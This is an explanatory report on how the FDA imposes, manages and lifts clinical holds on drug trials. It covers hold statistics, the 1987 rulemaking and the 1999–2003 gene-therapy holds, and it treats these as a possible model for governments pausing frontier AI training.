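# FDA clinical holds as a model for pausing frontier AI training

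## What a clinical hold is and when the FDA can impose one

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one that is already running. The FDA issues it to the trial's sponsor (the company, institution or person responsible to the FDA for the trial), and it lasts until the FDA tells the sponsor that the trial may proceed. A hold does not ban the drug. The FDA has to give its reasons in writing, and the sponsor can start or resume the trial once it has addressed them to the agency's satisfaction.

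Clinical holds are worth studying for anyone who wants a government to be able to pause the training of a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time). The FDA has decades of practice at stopping an experiment partway, for stated reasons and without ending the whole project, while AI training has no settled counterpart. Whether the practice would carry over depends on the details of the drug rules, particularly who has to show what before a trial may start.

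### From the laboratory to a Phase 3 trial

A candidate drug is first tested in test tubes and laboratory animals. Federal trial rules largely don't apply at this stage, because the *Investigational New Drug Application* part of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 312) exempts drugs intended solely for laboratory and animal tests if they meet certain shipping conditions. The heavier obligations start when somebody proposes to give the drug to people. US law bars an unapproved drug from crossing state lines, so a trial needs an exemption. *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023), a procedure manual for the FDA's biologics centre, describes the investigational new drug application, or IND, as a request for this exemption.

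An IND contains the protocol, or detailed plan, for each study, a description of how the manufacturer makes and checks the drug, and the results of laboratory and animal studies of its toxicity. It must also identify the people who evaluated those results and concluded that a human trial was reasonably safe. The amount of evidence the FDA expects depends on the drug and the trial. A new kind of drug with suspected dangers needs more than a familiar one, and a very short trial may need only limited data on the drug's chemical stability.

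Trials of a previously untested drug generally run in three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 is the first use in humans, usually in 20 to 80 closely monitored patients or healthy volunteers, and it shows how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as doses rise. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, normally in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand people and gathers the evidence on benefits and risks that the FDA needs to decide whether to approve the drug.

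The sponsor does not need the FDA's approval to begin a trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a hold within that time. The FDA can also let the trial start sooner. Emergency research on patients who cannot give informed consent is an exception and needs written authorisation first. When the FDA overhauled these rules in 1987, some companies and other commenters complained that the word "application" wrongly implied a need for permission, and one proposed "notice" instead. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), the FDA kept the name but agreed that sponsors do not need to obtain approval, although their trials are subject to review before they start.

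Once an IND is in effect, the sponsor can add a new study as soon as it has sent the protocol to the FDA and an ethics board has approved it, with no second 30-day wait. The FDA may comment and advise throughout, but the sponsor does not have to act on its comments unless they come with a hold order. The system therefore depends heavily on the hold, because the FDA has to act to stop a trial, often within a month, while a regulator that had to license every trial could stop one by withholding approval.

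### The grounds for a hold

The FDA was already imposing clinical holds before 1987, when it wrote the procedure into its regulations, now section 312.42 of Title 21. According to the Federal Register (1998), Congress used the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 to write several of the existing procedures for investigational drugs into section 505(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. One of these requires the FDA to reply within 30 days to a complete response, which is a submission that answers every deficiency behind a hold.

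The main ground for putting a Phase 1 trial on hold is that participants face, or would face, "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include that phrase, and "unreasonable" leaves room for judgement. The FDA gave some idea of how it thinks about risk in its 1987 rulemaking, when it discussed which studies of marketed drugs need an IND. A commenter pointed out that a high dose might suit patients with a very serious illness but be wrong for a study of a milder one. The FDA agreed, and said that the risk might be identical in both groups but that whether it is acceptable depends on what the patients stand to gain. The same distinction explains why a toxic cancer drug can be tested in people.

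The FDA can also hold a Phase 1 trial if the investigators, the doctors who would run it, lack the training and experience to do so, or if the investigator brochure, which summarizes what is known about the drug for them, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete. Since FDA's *Clinical hold for products intended for life threatening conditions* (2000), the agency has also been able to hold a trial for a life-threatening disease if the trial excludes men or women with the disease because they could have children and the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. There are exceptions, such as when a parallel study admits the excluded group.

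The remaining Phase 1 ground, which matters most for any comparison with AI, is that the IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks. The FDA can impose a hold on this ground without showing that the drug is dangerous, or even that it probably is. *Clinical Hold Decision*, an archived handbook page from the agency's drug centre, CDER, says the centre uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study can go ahead without unreasonable risk. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives as examples a drug whose impurities point to a health hazard and one whose impurities the sponsor has not defined well enough for the FDA to assess their risk. Animal studies that do not support the planned dose or duration can also justify a hold, as can poor-quality toxicology that leaves a warning sign unexplored.

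The 30-day rule makes this ground almost unavoidable. If the FDA could object only to demonstrated dangers, a sponsor that had barely tested its drug would give the agency little to object to, and the trial would begin by default. Letting the FDA stop a trial because evidence is missing puts the burden of producing that evidence on the sponsor, even though the sponsor doesn't need approval to start.

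The FDA can put a Phase 2 or Phase 3 trial on hold for any of the reasons that apply to Phase 1, or because its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". These trials are meant to establish whether the drug works, and one that cannot do so exposes hundreds or thousands of people to risk for nothing. The FDA accepts weaker science in Phase 1 as long as the participants are safe.

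The FDA has further grounds for holding studies that are not designed to be adequate and well-controlled, such as those without a proper comparison group. It may stop one of these because it is drawing patients away from a better trial, because there is too little of the drug for both, or because good trials already strongly suggest that the drug does not work. It may also stop one because the Commissioner, who heads the agency, finds that the study would not be in the public interest. Expanded access programmes give patients an unapproved drug as treatment and not mainly as research. Under the current text, the FDA may hold such a programme if it does not meet the criteria for starting it or no longer meets them. These powers go well beyond protecting the people taking the drug, but nearly all of them concern weak studies or access outside ordinary trials.

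### How the FDA imposes one

If a reviewer finds a serious problem in a new IND, the FDA must try to resolve it with the sponsor through discussion before imposing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018) requires the drug centre to include a manager at team-leader level or higher in that discussion. The biologics centre aims, resources permitting, to ask its questions by day 21, which leaves the sponsor a few days to answer and the reviewers a few days to read the answer before the review period ends.

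If that fails, the decision goes to the division director, who heads the unit reviewing the IND. In the drug centre, no one below the director may make it. The FDA can give the order by telephone without waiting for the paperwork. The order must identify which studies have to stop and briefly explain why. For a commercial drug in the drug centre, the director joins the call. The biologics centre may notify a sponsor by email or fax and then schedule a call to clarify its reasons, but the FDA instructs staff not to treat that call as a chance for the sponsor to rebut them.

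A letter signed by the division director must follow as soon as possible and no more than 30 days after the hold began. It sets out the specific deficiencies and the steps the sponsor must take. If reviewers have other comments on the trial, the letter must mark them as separate from the hold, so that the sponsor can tell which changes are required before the trial can restart. The sponsor may therefore wait up to a month, with its trial stopped, knowing little more than an outline of the FDA's reasons.

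The same steps apply, with less time pressure, to a trial already under way, usually in response to new information such as a safety report or an amended protocol. If the sponsor suspects that the drug caused an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, it must tell the FDA within 7 calendar days of first learning of the reaction. It must report other serious and unexpected suspected reactions within 15 days of deciding that they qualify. Much of the evidence for holding an ongoing trial therefore comes from the sponsor, which wants the trial to continue.

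### What stops, and what carries on

A full hold covers all the trials under an IND. A partial hold covers only some of them, or only part of one, such as a higher dose. The FDA can also use a partial hold to let current trials continue while it blocks new ones until the sponsor has addressed the agency's concerns. In 1987, a commenter objected that a study with six investigators should not be stopped because one was unqualified. The agency replied that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part.

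When a proposed trial is put on hold, it may not give anyone the drug. An ongoing trial on hold may not enrol new participants and start them on the drug, and those already in the trial should stop taking it unless the FDA specifically lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA might allow this if stopping suddenly would harm them.

During a clinical hold, investigators can keep observing people who have already had the drug, including through examinations and blood tests, and the sponsor must still investigate safety information. Laboratory and animal work can also continue because the IND rules don't cover it. Some holds are hard to resolve without this work, since a sponsor whose animal data don't support its dose may need to collect better data. The FDA can stop dosing while allowing these other activities because giving a person a drug is a distinct act. It is much less clear what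 the equivalent of dosing would be in training an AI model.

Termination is more drastic than a hold. It ends every trial under the IND, and the sponsor has to recall or otherwise dispose of unused stocks of the drug. The *Termination* section of the Code of Federal Regulations includes forms of misconduct that do not appear on the list of grounds for holds, such as untrue statements in the IND, failure to report serious reactions and commercial promotion of the drug. The sponsor also gets more protection than it does under a hold. The FDA must normally propose the termination in writing and allow 30 days for a reply, and if it rejects the reply it must offer a hearing. It can terminate first and hold the hearing afterwards only if there is an "immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", and the director of the whole drug or biologics centre must make that decision.

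A long hold can lead to termination. If all studies under an IND have been on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the IND inactive, and after five years of inactivity it may terminate it. Generally, though, the FDA uses holds as a quick, reversible measure that requires little procedure, and reserves termination, which is slower, for cases where it wants the work to end.

### Who can stop a trial before the FDA does

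Sponsors often act before the FDA does. A sponsor can withdraw its IND at any time, and it can change a protocol at once to remove an apparent immediate hazard, then tell the FDA and the ethics board afterwards. More commonly, it pauses dosing while it finds out what happened.

Ethics boards, known in the United States as institutional review boards, must approve each study before it begins and keep it under review. A board can suspend or withdraw its approval if a study does not follow the board's requirements or has caused unexpected serious harm to participants. Many larger trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the results during the trial. In a blinded trial, where patients and doctors do not know who is receiving the drug, the committee can compare the groups without revealing the assignments to the people conducting the study. It then recommends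 that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but a recommendation to stop is hard to ignore.

Sponsors can also commit in advance to pausing a trial by writing stopping rules into its protocol. For example, a rule may require dosing to pause after any death that might be due to the drug, or after two severe reactions in the same dose group. The people who write these rules do not yet know which patient will fall ill or how close the trial will be to finishing, so they have less reason to explain away a death or reaction.

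The FDA can impose a hold even when the sponsor has already stopped the trial. Under a policy the biologics centre added in September 2023, if a sponsor reports that it has imposed a "safety stop" and is investigating, the FDA may put the trial on hold without first trying to resolve the matter. The hold may not change anything for patients that day, because dosing has already stopped, but the company can no longer decide on its own when to restart.

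### The objections of 1987

Before issuing the 1987 rules, the FDA received more than 50 comments from manufacturers, trade associations, health professionals, consumer organisations and others. Several supported putting the hold procedure into the regulations. Commenters disagreed most sharply about trial design. Some argued that the FDA should not stop a study merely because it thought the science poor, and one said that only a well-founded safety concern could justify interrupting a project on which a company had spent so much time and money. The opposing argument was that bad design is itself a safety problem because it exposes people to risk without good reason, and that the FDA should therefore judge design in Phase 1 as well.

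The FDA took a position between them. In its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, it defended the power to judge the design of later trials because this spares participants a useless risk and saves time on studies that could never support approval. It said it had deliberately used the word "clearly" in the rule to place a substantial burden on itself. In Phase 1 it would defer to sponsors, except where design affected safety. About 80 percent of early investigations never led to a marketing application, so perfecting all of them would waste effort, and the FDA wanted fewer obstacles to scientific creativity. It conceded that some poor studies might go ahead. The FDA was judging whether closer review was worth the effort and the obstacles to research, more than rebutting the safety argument, and its judgement depends on Phase 1 trials being small.

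A more radical idea was to let sponsors take their early INDs to private "Outside Review Boards" instead of the FDA. Six comments supported it and twelve opposed it. The opponents expected sponsors to shop around for lenient boards, and they doubted that a board would be independent if its parent institution took large grants from the company under review. The FDA did not adopt the idea, but it invited proposals for a pilot and asked who would pay for the boards and whom they would answer to.

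One commenter asked for 48 hours' notice of a hold imposed for safety reasons, longer notice of any other hold, and a right to speak to the responsible official before the hold took effect. Another accepted immediate holds where participants' safety or rights were at stake, but wanted every other hold to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing. The FDA refused both requests. It said that its reviewers had only 30 days to judge a new trial and that sponsors could then change the trial substantially without advance notice, so it needed a procedure as quick and informal as the sponsors' own. The argument has some force, because a sponsor that can start a trial without permission has a weak case for requiring a hearing before the regulator can stop it.

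Sponsors did win some smaller points. The final rule required the FDA to name the affected studies when it first announced a hold and to give written reasons within 30 days, rather than the 15 it had proposed. The rule also replaced a formal appeals process, which sponsors had rarely used with success, with an ombudsman for procedural complaints and informal meetings, sometimes with outside experts, for scientific ones. Sponsors still use these channels to dispute a hold, and may not resume the trial until the FDA allows it.

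## How sponsors get holds lifted, and how often they do

To get a hold lifted, a sponsor has to answer every deficiency listed in the hold letter. Sometimes this requires new data, such as another animal study, but in other cases the sponsor can change the protocol, for instance by adding safety checks, or argue from existing data that the drug did not cause the effect that worried the reviewers. The rules allow such arguments because the FDA will let a trial resume if the sponsor corrects the deficiencies or "otherwise satisfies the agency" that the trial can proceed.

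A submission that addresses every deficiency on the list is a complete response and starts the FDA's 30-day clock. Under the drug centre's manual, FDA's *IND Clinical Holds*, the response is complete even if the reviewers find the answers unconvincing. The biologics centre asks whether the response is adequate for a decision, which arguably gives its reviewers more room to turn away a thin one.

In guidance issued in 2000, the FDA tells sponsors to print "CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE" in large, bold letters at the top of the cover letter and to leave out everything unrelated to the hold. Sponsors should reply separately to any FDA comments on other parts of the trial.

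Some sponsors cannot write the whole answer to a hold themselves, because a supplier may keep its manufacturing details in a confidential "master file" at the FDA, which the sponsor cites but cannot read. If the problem is in that file, the biologics centre may tell the sponsor the general subject but gives the details only to the supplier. Under the January 2026 version of the FDA procedure, the supplier amends its file, and the sponsor then submits a signed letter from the supplier confirming the amendment.

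### A worked example: staggered doses

The FDA gives the example of a sponsor that plans to dose all participants at the same time with a drug that has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction. If a company doses eight volunteers on one morning and the drug makes people seriously ill within hours, all eight will have taken it before anyone knows.

The company can fix this by rewriting the protocol so that one volunteer takes the drug first and the others wait until an observation period has passed and a doctor has reviewed the results. In its response, the company should justify the length of the wait, perhaps from how quickly reactions appeared in animals, and state which symptoms would stop further dosing. The drug has not changed, but a bad reaction would now probably injure one person instead of eight.

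Suppose the hold letter also asked for a certificate of analysis, which reports the test results for a batch of the drug. If the company sends the new schedule without the certificate, its response is incomplete and the clock does not start. If it sends both, the response is complete, even if the schedule allows only an hour between volunteers when reactions in animals took a day to appear. The FDA must then decide, and would probably keep the hold.

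### The 30-day clock

The drug centre has 14 days to tell a sponsor that its response is incomplete. It introduced this time limit in February 2018, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). The biologics centre can take up to 30 days, so a sponsor that overlooks one item there may lose a month before it finds out. A sponsor that sends more data during the review also risks a delay, because the FDA can either review the addition in the time left or start a new 30-day period.

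The FDA must reply in writing, with its reasons, within 30 days of receiving a sponsor's complete response. It can lift the hold, keep it, or replace a full hold with a partial one. If the response reveals new deficiencies, the FDA can keep the hold because of them, and the sponsor must then respond again.

If the FDA misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped under the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). For a new application, by contrast, the trial may begin if the FDA does not respond within 30 days. After a hold, a late FDA review delays the sponsor but does not expose participants to a risk that nobody has finished assessing.

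Sponsors have fairly weak protection against delay. FDA staff are supposed to telephone the sponsor to explain how far they have got and what they are doing to finish. When Congress renewed the fees that drug companies pay towards FDA reviews, the agency committed to answering at least 75 percent of complete responses on time in fiscal 1998 and set a goal of at least 90 percent for fiscal 1999 to 2002. It measured its performance only on commercial applications.

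Lifting a hold does not certify that the drug is safe. In January 2022 the FDA placed a partial hold on studies combining Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab with another drug, then lifted it that April. Two years later Gilead abandoned a Phase 3 leukaemia trial because a magrolimab combination had not worked and patients faced a higher risk of death. The FDA then placed a hold on all magrolimab studies in that leukaemia and a related blood disorder. In 2016 the FDA lifted a hold on Juno's JCAR015 before the cause of the problem was known.

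### Disputing a hold, or letting it lapse

A sponsor that thinks the FDA is wrong can ask it to reconsider through the ombudsman and the informal meetings that date from the 1987 rules. The sponsor may bring its own consultants to a meeting on a scientific dispute, but the FDA decides whether to invite other outside experts. The agency can refer major unresolved questions to one of its standing advisory committees.

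Applications at both centres can also go to formal dispute resolution, in which more senior officials review a decision. *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2020), a law article, notes that the FDA's offices use various names for such processes. The trial stays on hold during the review, so a sponsor that could produce the missing data in a few weeks has little reason to spend months disputing the need for it.

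Few sponsors seem to have gone to court over a hold. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) describes one that did. In November 2019, Regenxbio asked a federal court to set aside a partial hold on its gene therapy for one eye disease and a full hold on the same product for another. It claimed the FDA had acted without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, though the timing alone does not show that the lawsuit was the reason.

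Other sponsors stop trying to get the hold lifted. The FDA can make an application inactive after a year on full hold, either at the sponsor's request or after giving the sponsor 30 days to object. Investigators must then return or dispose of the drug. To revive the application, the sponsor has to submit a new plan and protocols and wait up to 30 days for the FDA to review them. The rule against restarting a held trial without notice from the FDA has no exception for inactive applications.

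### How many new trials get off hold

In a one-year pilot study published in the *Journal of Investigative Medicine*, FDA researchers examined how often this process succeeds. Of the 1,410 applications newly submitted to the drug centre in fiscal 2013, the FDA put 125, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days. The researchers read the hold letters and followed these 125 applications for a year after the hold. In that time 64 became active, after a median of 111 days. The quickest took 32 days and the slowest 341.

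The median of 111 days can mislead because it leaves out the 61 applications that were still on hold after a year or that the sponsor had withdrawn. If those count as unreleased, the median for all 125 is the 63rd release, the second slowest of the 64. A sponsor with a new hold therefore had about an even chance of getting it lifted within a year, and the typical wait was probably much closer to 341 days than to 111.

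The researchers emphasised that more than 95 percent of all new applications became active within a year, and concluded that the FDA's initial review does not substantially delay most drug programmes. That conclusion is fair for applications as a whole, since most never go on hold, but nearly half of those that were held had not restarted a year later. Drugs for rare diseases came off hold more often (19 of 25, compared with 45 of 100 others), but the rare-disease group is small and the study did not test why it did better.

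The FDA may take up to 30 days to send the hold letter and another 30 to review a complete response, so sponsors could have spent as many as 60 of the 111 days waiting for the agency. The study did not measure this waiting time separately.

### What the holds were for

Clinical problems, mostly in the trial plan, contributed to 67 of the 125 holds, product quality to 60 and animal toxicology to 39. Some letters cited more than one type of problem. But the study's abstract and *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, advice for sponsors from the US National Institutes of Health, both rank product quality first. That ranking is correct only for letters that cited a single type of problem, of which 35 cited product quality and 34 cited clinical problems.

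Only five of the 67 holds with clinical reasons were imposed because of a safety signal seen in humans. In most of the other 62, the protocol lacked safeguards, such as suitable rules for selecting patients, recording bad reactions or deciding when to stop dosing. In 22 of the 60 quality cases, the sponsor had not supplied proper certificates of analysis, and seven applications were missing all or major parts of the section on how the drug was made. In the toxicology cases, inadequate studies were more common than alarming results, although animals showed unacceptable toxicity in about a third of them.

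Most holds in this study were therefore due to missing information or a poor plan, which a sponsor can often correct without changing the drug.

The FDA's oncology analysis found a similar rate. *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), a Medscape article reposted by Awesome Capital, reports that the agency put 75 of 956 cancer products (7.8 percent) on hold among applications submitted from 2014 to 2017. Two thirds of these holds came before a Phase 1 trial began, usually over safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising it or the choice of patients. First-in-human trials and inexperienced sponsors accounted for most holds.

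It is harder to estimate a hold rate from a third FDA project. *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, by Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues, covers more than 1,000 applications that the drug centre received between June 2016 and June 2021, and examines quality problems in 147 commercial and 211 research applications on hold. The centre receives about 1,500 new applications a year, so the sample is only a fraction of the period's total, and the abstract does not explain how the team chose it. Dividing 358 by 1,000 gives a hold rate of about a third, four times the rate in the pilot study, but that figure may not apply to all applications.

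### Cell and gene therapies

Research on holds for cell and gene therapies relies mainly on what companies disclose, because neither the FDA nor a sponsor has to tell the public about a hold. Publicly traded companies usually tell their shareholders. A 2023 investigation described in the Medscape article found 33 holds announced from 2020 to 2022, 80 percent of which the FDA had lifted by the end of the study. The holds lasted 6.2 months on average, though some exceeded 19 months. Most followed a death, an adverse event or another clinical problem, and a quarter concerned manufacturing. The FDA required a change to the protocol for at least half of the holds it lifted.

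The release rate is not directly comparable to the much lower 51 percent in the pilot study. The pilot study covered only new applications and followed each for exactly a year, while the later investigation included trials already under way and followed some holds for longer. Companies that announce holds may also differ from those that don't.

CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) reports on a conference poster by Venkatesh and Pacifici, who counted 94 holds of all kinds between January 2020 and January 2024. They attributed 48 to clinical data, 27 to manufacturing and 19 to work done before human trials, and they too found that holds lasted 6.2 months on average. Cancer trials accounted for 43 percent of the holds but only 22 percent of all trials. They also concluded that cell and gene therapies receive a disproportionate number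 of holds.

That conclusion needs caution because the FDA's drug centre alone recorded 380 holds in fiscal 2022, about four times as many as the poster found across the whole agency in four years. The imbalance could partly reflect which kinds of company are listed on stock exchanges. Public records also seem to miss many cancer holds. In a preprint, Goonewardene, Hegde and colleagues found only 39 disclosed oncology holds from 2016 to 2021, while the FDA's analysis found 75 among four years of applications.

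### Why the annual totals disagree

The most widely quoted total comes from the Wall Street Journal, which obtained some of its data through a freedom of information request. The Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) reproduces the newspaper's figures of 747 holds in 2022 up to mid-December, an average of 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, and an average of 557 a year in the five years before that.

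Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal 2022 (259 full and 121 partial) and 115 at the biologics centre in calendar 2022. The combined total of 495 is about 250 lower than the newspaper's. The drug centre's fiscal year starts three months before the calendar year, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The gap also doesn't seem limited to 2022. In 2018 the drug centre had 234 holds and the biologics centre had 147 on cell and gene therapies. Adding 95 for the biologics centre's other products, the highest figure it recorded for them in any year, brings the total to 476, still well below the newspaper's five-year average. The sources may be counting different things. For example, one application can cover several trials, so a count of stopped trials would be higher than a count of applications on hold. Until someone confirms this explanation,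 the 747 and the 495 should not go into the same trend line.

The trends also differ between centres. Holds at the drug centre rose 62 percent between 2018 and 2022, while cell and gene therapy holds fell from 147 to 70. The newspaper's figures rose partly because there were more applications. Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose 66 percent and applications rose 43 percent, so holds per application rose about 16 percent.

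### The complaint about repeated questions

Some critics say delays are much longer than the formal deadlines suggest. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on day 29 of its first review. He said sponsors then end up preparing "the equivalent of a mini new drug application" just to run more tests, and that some trials never come off hold, even after three, four or five rounds. He also said the FDA used to leave questions about whether a drug works until Phase 3, and that some suspect it now asks them early to gain time.

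The procedures allow such rounds because the FDA can find new deficiencies in each response, and each complete response starts another 30-day review. But under the drug centre's manual, reviewers at this stage should generally not raise the kind of deficiency that belongs in the review of a marketing application. If Scheineson is right, some reviewers are not following that advice.

Peter Marks, then director of the biologics centre, attributed the large number of cell and gene therapy holds to growth in the number of trials, inexperienced sponsors and applications that lacked key information. He also mentioned his centre's workload. These reasons plausibly explain why the FDA imposes many holds, and the incomplete applications in the pilot study are consistent with them. They do not explain why a sponsor that has answered the first list would receive a second and a third.

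In March 2023 the two parties' leaders on a House health subcommittee wrote to Marks with the related concern that his centre was using holds for problems it could have settled by talking to sponsors. In May he said the centre would look for "more mutually agreeable ways" to handle some issues. That December it adopted its day-21 target for questions, which addresses the complaint about last-minute questions but not the one about repeated rounds.

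The available studies cannot settle the dispute. The pilot study's 61 unreleased applications could have come from sponsors stuck in endless questioning, or from sponsors that ran out of money, lost interest or never replied. Telling these cases apart would require the dates and contents of every response and every FDA reply, and most of that correspondence is confidential.

### The harms that holds prevent

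None of these studies estimates how many deaths or injuries holds have prevented, which would require knowing what would have happened if the original trials had gone ahead. The drawbacks are easier to see. Holds delay trials by months, and some patients have to stop taking a drug that may be helping them. The 2023 investigation also found that companies' share prices fell after a hold and generally did not recover when the FDA lifted it.

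In December 2023 the FDA put Iovance's cell therapy for lung cancer on hold after a death that might have been related to the treatment patients receive beforehand. It lifted the hold in March 2024, after the company added safety measures and monitoring. If later patients stay well, that would not show whether the new measures protected them or the first death was a rare event that would not have recurred anyway.

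The FDA can also be right to stop a trial that turns out not to have been dangerous. It halted enrolment in Innate Pharma's lymphoma trials in October 2023 after a patient died. According to the company, the FDA lifted the hold the following January, after both had concluded that the drug had not caused the death. The hold may have prevented no injuries, but nobody could have known that when the patient died.

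Counting holds also misses trials that became safer without one. The FDA said in its 2000 guidance that it resolves most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate patient monitoring, by talking to the sponsor. Other sponsors presumably fix their protocols before filing because they know the agency can stop them. Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA deputy commissioner, and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the agency disclose each hold and publish a summary of its reasons within 10 days of imposing or lifting it. Researchers could then compare holds across similar drugs, but the record would still omit problems that sponsors fixed beforehand.

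## Gene therapy, 1999 to 2003: holds on one institution and on a whole class of trials

Most holds stop work under a single application, but the FDA can stop many trials at once when it thinks they share a danger. In January 2000 it stopped every gene therapy trial sponsored by an institute at the University of Pennsylvania after a volunteer died in one of them. Three years later it stopped about 27 US trials because two children in a French trial had developed leukaemia. The 2003 action is the closer precedent for a hold covering several AI developers, because it did not depend on any fault by the sponsors whose trials it stopped.

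### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The most common form kills boys soon after birth, but the University of Pennsylvania trial was for adults with a partial deficiency. Researchers at the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy gave them a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the affected gene, and raised the dose from one small group to the next.

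Gelsinger died on 17 September 1999 of an immune reaction to the treatment. The institute said in *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac) that it had halted the trial immediately and had told the FDA before he died that his condition was deteriorating. Its researchers came to suspect that the proteins on the virus's surface had caused the reaction, according to *Penn Researcher Could Lose Drug-Testing Privileges* (The Pennsylvania Gazette).

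FDA staff then spent about seven weeks examining the institute's records. Under the protocol, a single severe (Grade III) reaction should have halted the study. The FDA said in its *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000) that the trial had continued after five participants had unexplained Grade III reactions that the dose might have caused. It acknowledged that the institute had reported some other severe reactions and that the FDA had allowed one more participant after each report. In its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), the FDA limited this charge to two participants with raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver injury.

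The institute had also treated people who did not qualify. The trial admitted only people with blood ammonia below 70 micromoles per litre, but one man's readings were 114 three days before treatment and 91 the day before. Participants' names are redacted in the FDA's letters, but the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that inspectors had found Gelsinger's ammonia level too high. The limit was originally 50, and the institute left the increase off the list of amendments it gave its ethics board. Another participant's antibody level was exactly at a cutoff, though the protocol required it to be below. The FDA had refused to drop that cutoff about two weeks earlier.

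The ethics board could have slowed the trial, but the institute sent it misleading reports. In August 1997 the institute reported no adverse effects in the first three participants, although all three had suffered them. In August 1999, the month before Gelsinger died, it reported no significant toxicity and left out Grade III reactions in six people. James Wilson, who directed the institute and led the trial, replied that later annual reports had corrected the earlier ones. The FDA answered that the board had needed the correct figures a year sooner, when it was considering whether to allow higher doses.

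In October 1998 a monkey given the same virus developed a dangerous clotting disorder within two days, and researchers put down two others that had become severely ill with the disorder after receiving related viruses. Three weeks later the institute treated another person without adding this risk to the consent form. Wilson conceded some other omissions from the form.

According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the institute admitted lapses but denied that they had led to Gelsinger's death. This is plausible for lapses such as missed blood counts, but harder to accept for the ammonia limit and the stopping rule, since following either might have kept him out of the trial.

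### Stopping the institute's other trials

On 21 January 2000 the FDA put all eight of the institute's applications on hold. Only five of the eight studies were active, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000). The FDA had inspected just one application, but in its letter to the institute, the FDA (2000) said the poor oversight it had found there raised "substantial concerns" about similar failures in the others, which would expose participants to a significant and unreasonable risk.

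The institute sponsored all eight trials, so it had to make sure that doctors followed the protocols, obtained proper consent and reported bad reactions. If it had failed to do this in one trial, the FDA had little reason to trust the safety reports from the other seven. The FDA did not claim that the treatments in those seven were toxic.

The FDA's conditions for lifting the hold followed from that reasoning. For each application, the institute had to submit a monitoring plan that listed everyone responsible for oversight and their duties. It also had to review every trial and either state that the investigators had followed the protocol and the rules, or report each deficiency and what it had done about it. The FDA did not ask for new animal or human data. One weakness of these conditions is that they required an organisation whose oversight the FDA distrusted to audit itself, although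 the letter allowed the institute to hand monitoring to an outside contractor.

In March the FDA rejected nearly all of the institute's explanations for the Gelsinger trial. University officials said they were disappointed that the agency appeared to discount a number of them, The Daily Pennsylvanian reported. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the institute's trials had to stay on hold until it corrected the violations. An outside panel's report, in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *IHGT review*, was more favorable and described the scientists as competent and receptive to the FDA's criticisms.

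The FDA explained its general approach two years later, in draft guidance called *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002). It argued mainly that a hold is faster than barring an investigator from receiving experimental drugs. Barring an investigator can take months or years because he or she has a right to a hearing, and can go on treating people in the meantime. In Wilson's case, the FDA began proceedings in November 2000 and was still offering him a hearing in February 2002.

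Under the draft, the FDA may hold any study in which the investigator is directly involved if the misconduct suggests that participants are in danger. An investigator who has concealed serious reactions, enrolled unsuitable patients or falsified safety data in one trial may do the same in another, whatever drug it tests. Poor record-keeping or an undisclosed financial interest would be less likely to justify a hold. The FDA said that it was more likely to act the more certain it was of the violation, but that preliminary evidence could be enough if it was credible and patients might be at substantial risk.

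The draft kept to the FDA's 1987 position that it would normally stop only the offending investigator's part of a trial, and a sponsor could get the hold lifted by replacing that investigator. The Pennsylvania hold was broader because the FDA had found fault with the sponsor's supervision, on which all eight applications depended, and replacing one investigator would not have fixed that.

### Two leukaemias in Paris

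The trials in the 2003 hold were linked by biology. Children with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID) have no working immune system because of a fault in one gene, and without treatment they die of infections in their first year. At the Necker Hospital in Paris, Alain Fischer and his colleagues took blood-forming stem cells from affected infants, used a retrovirus to add a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells to the infants. Nine of the 11 children gained a functioning immune system, but two of those nine developed leukaemia almost three years after treatment.

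A retrovirus inserts its genetic material into the chromosomes of the cell it infects. This makes it useful for gene therapy, because the cell passes the added gene on to all its descendants. But the researchers could not control where the added gene landed. If it lands beside a gene that promotes growth, it can switch that gene on and push the cell towards cancer. Biologists call this insertional mutagenesis.

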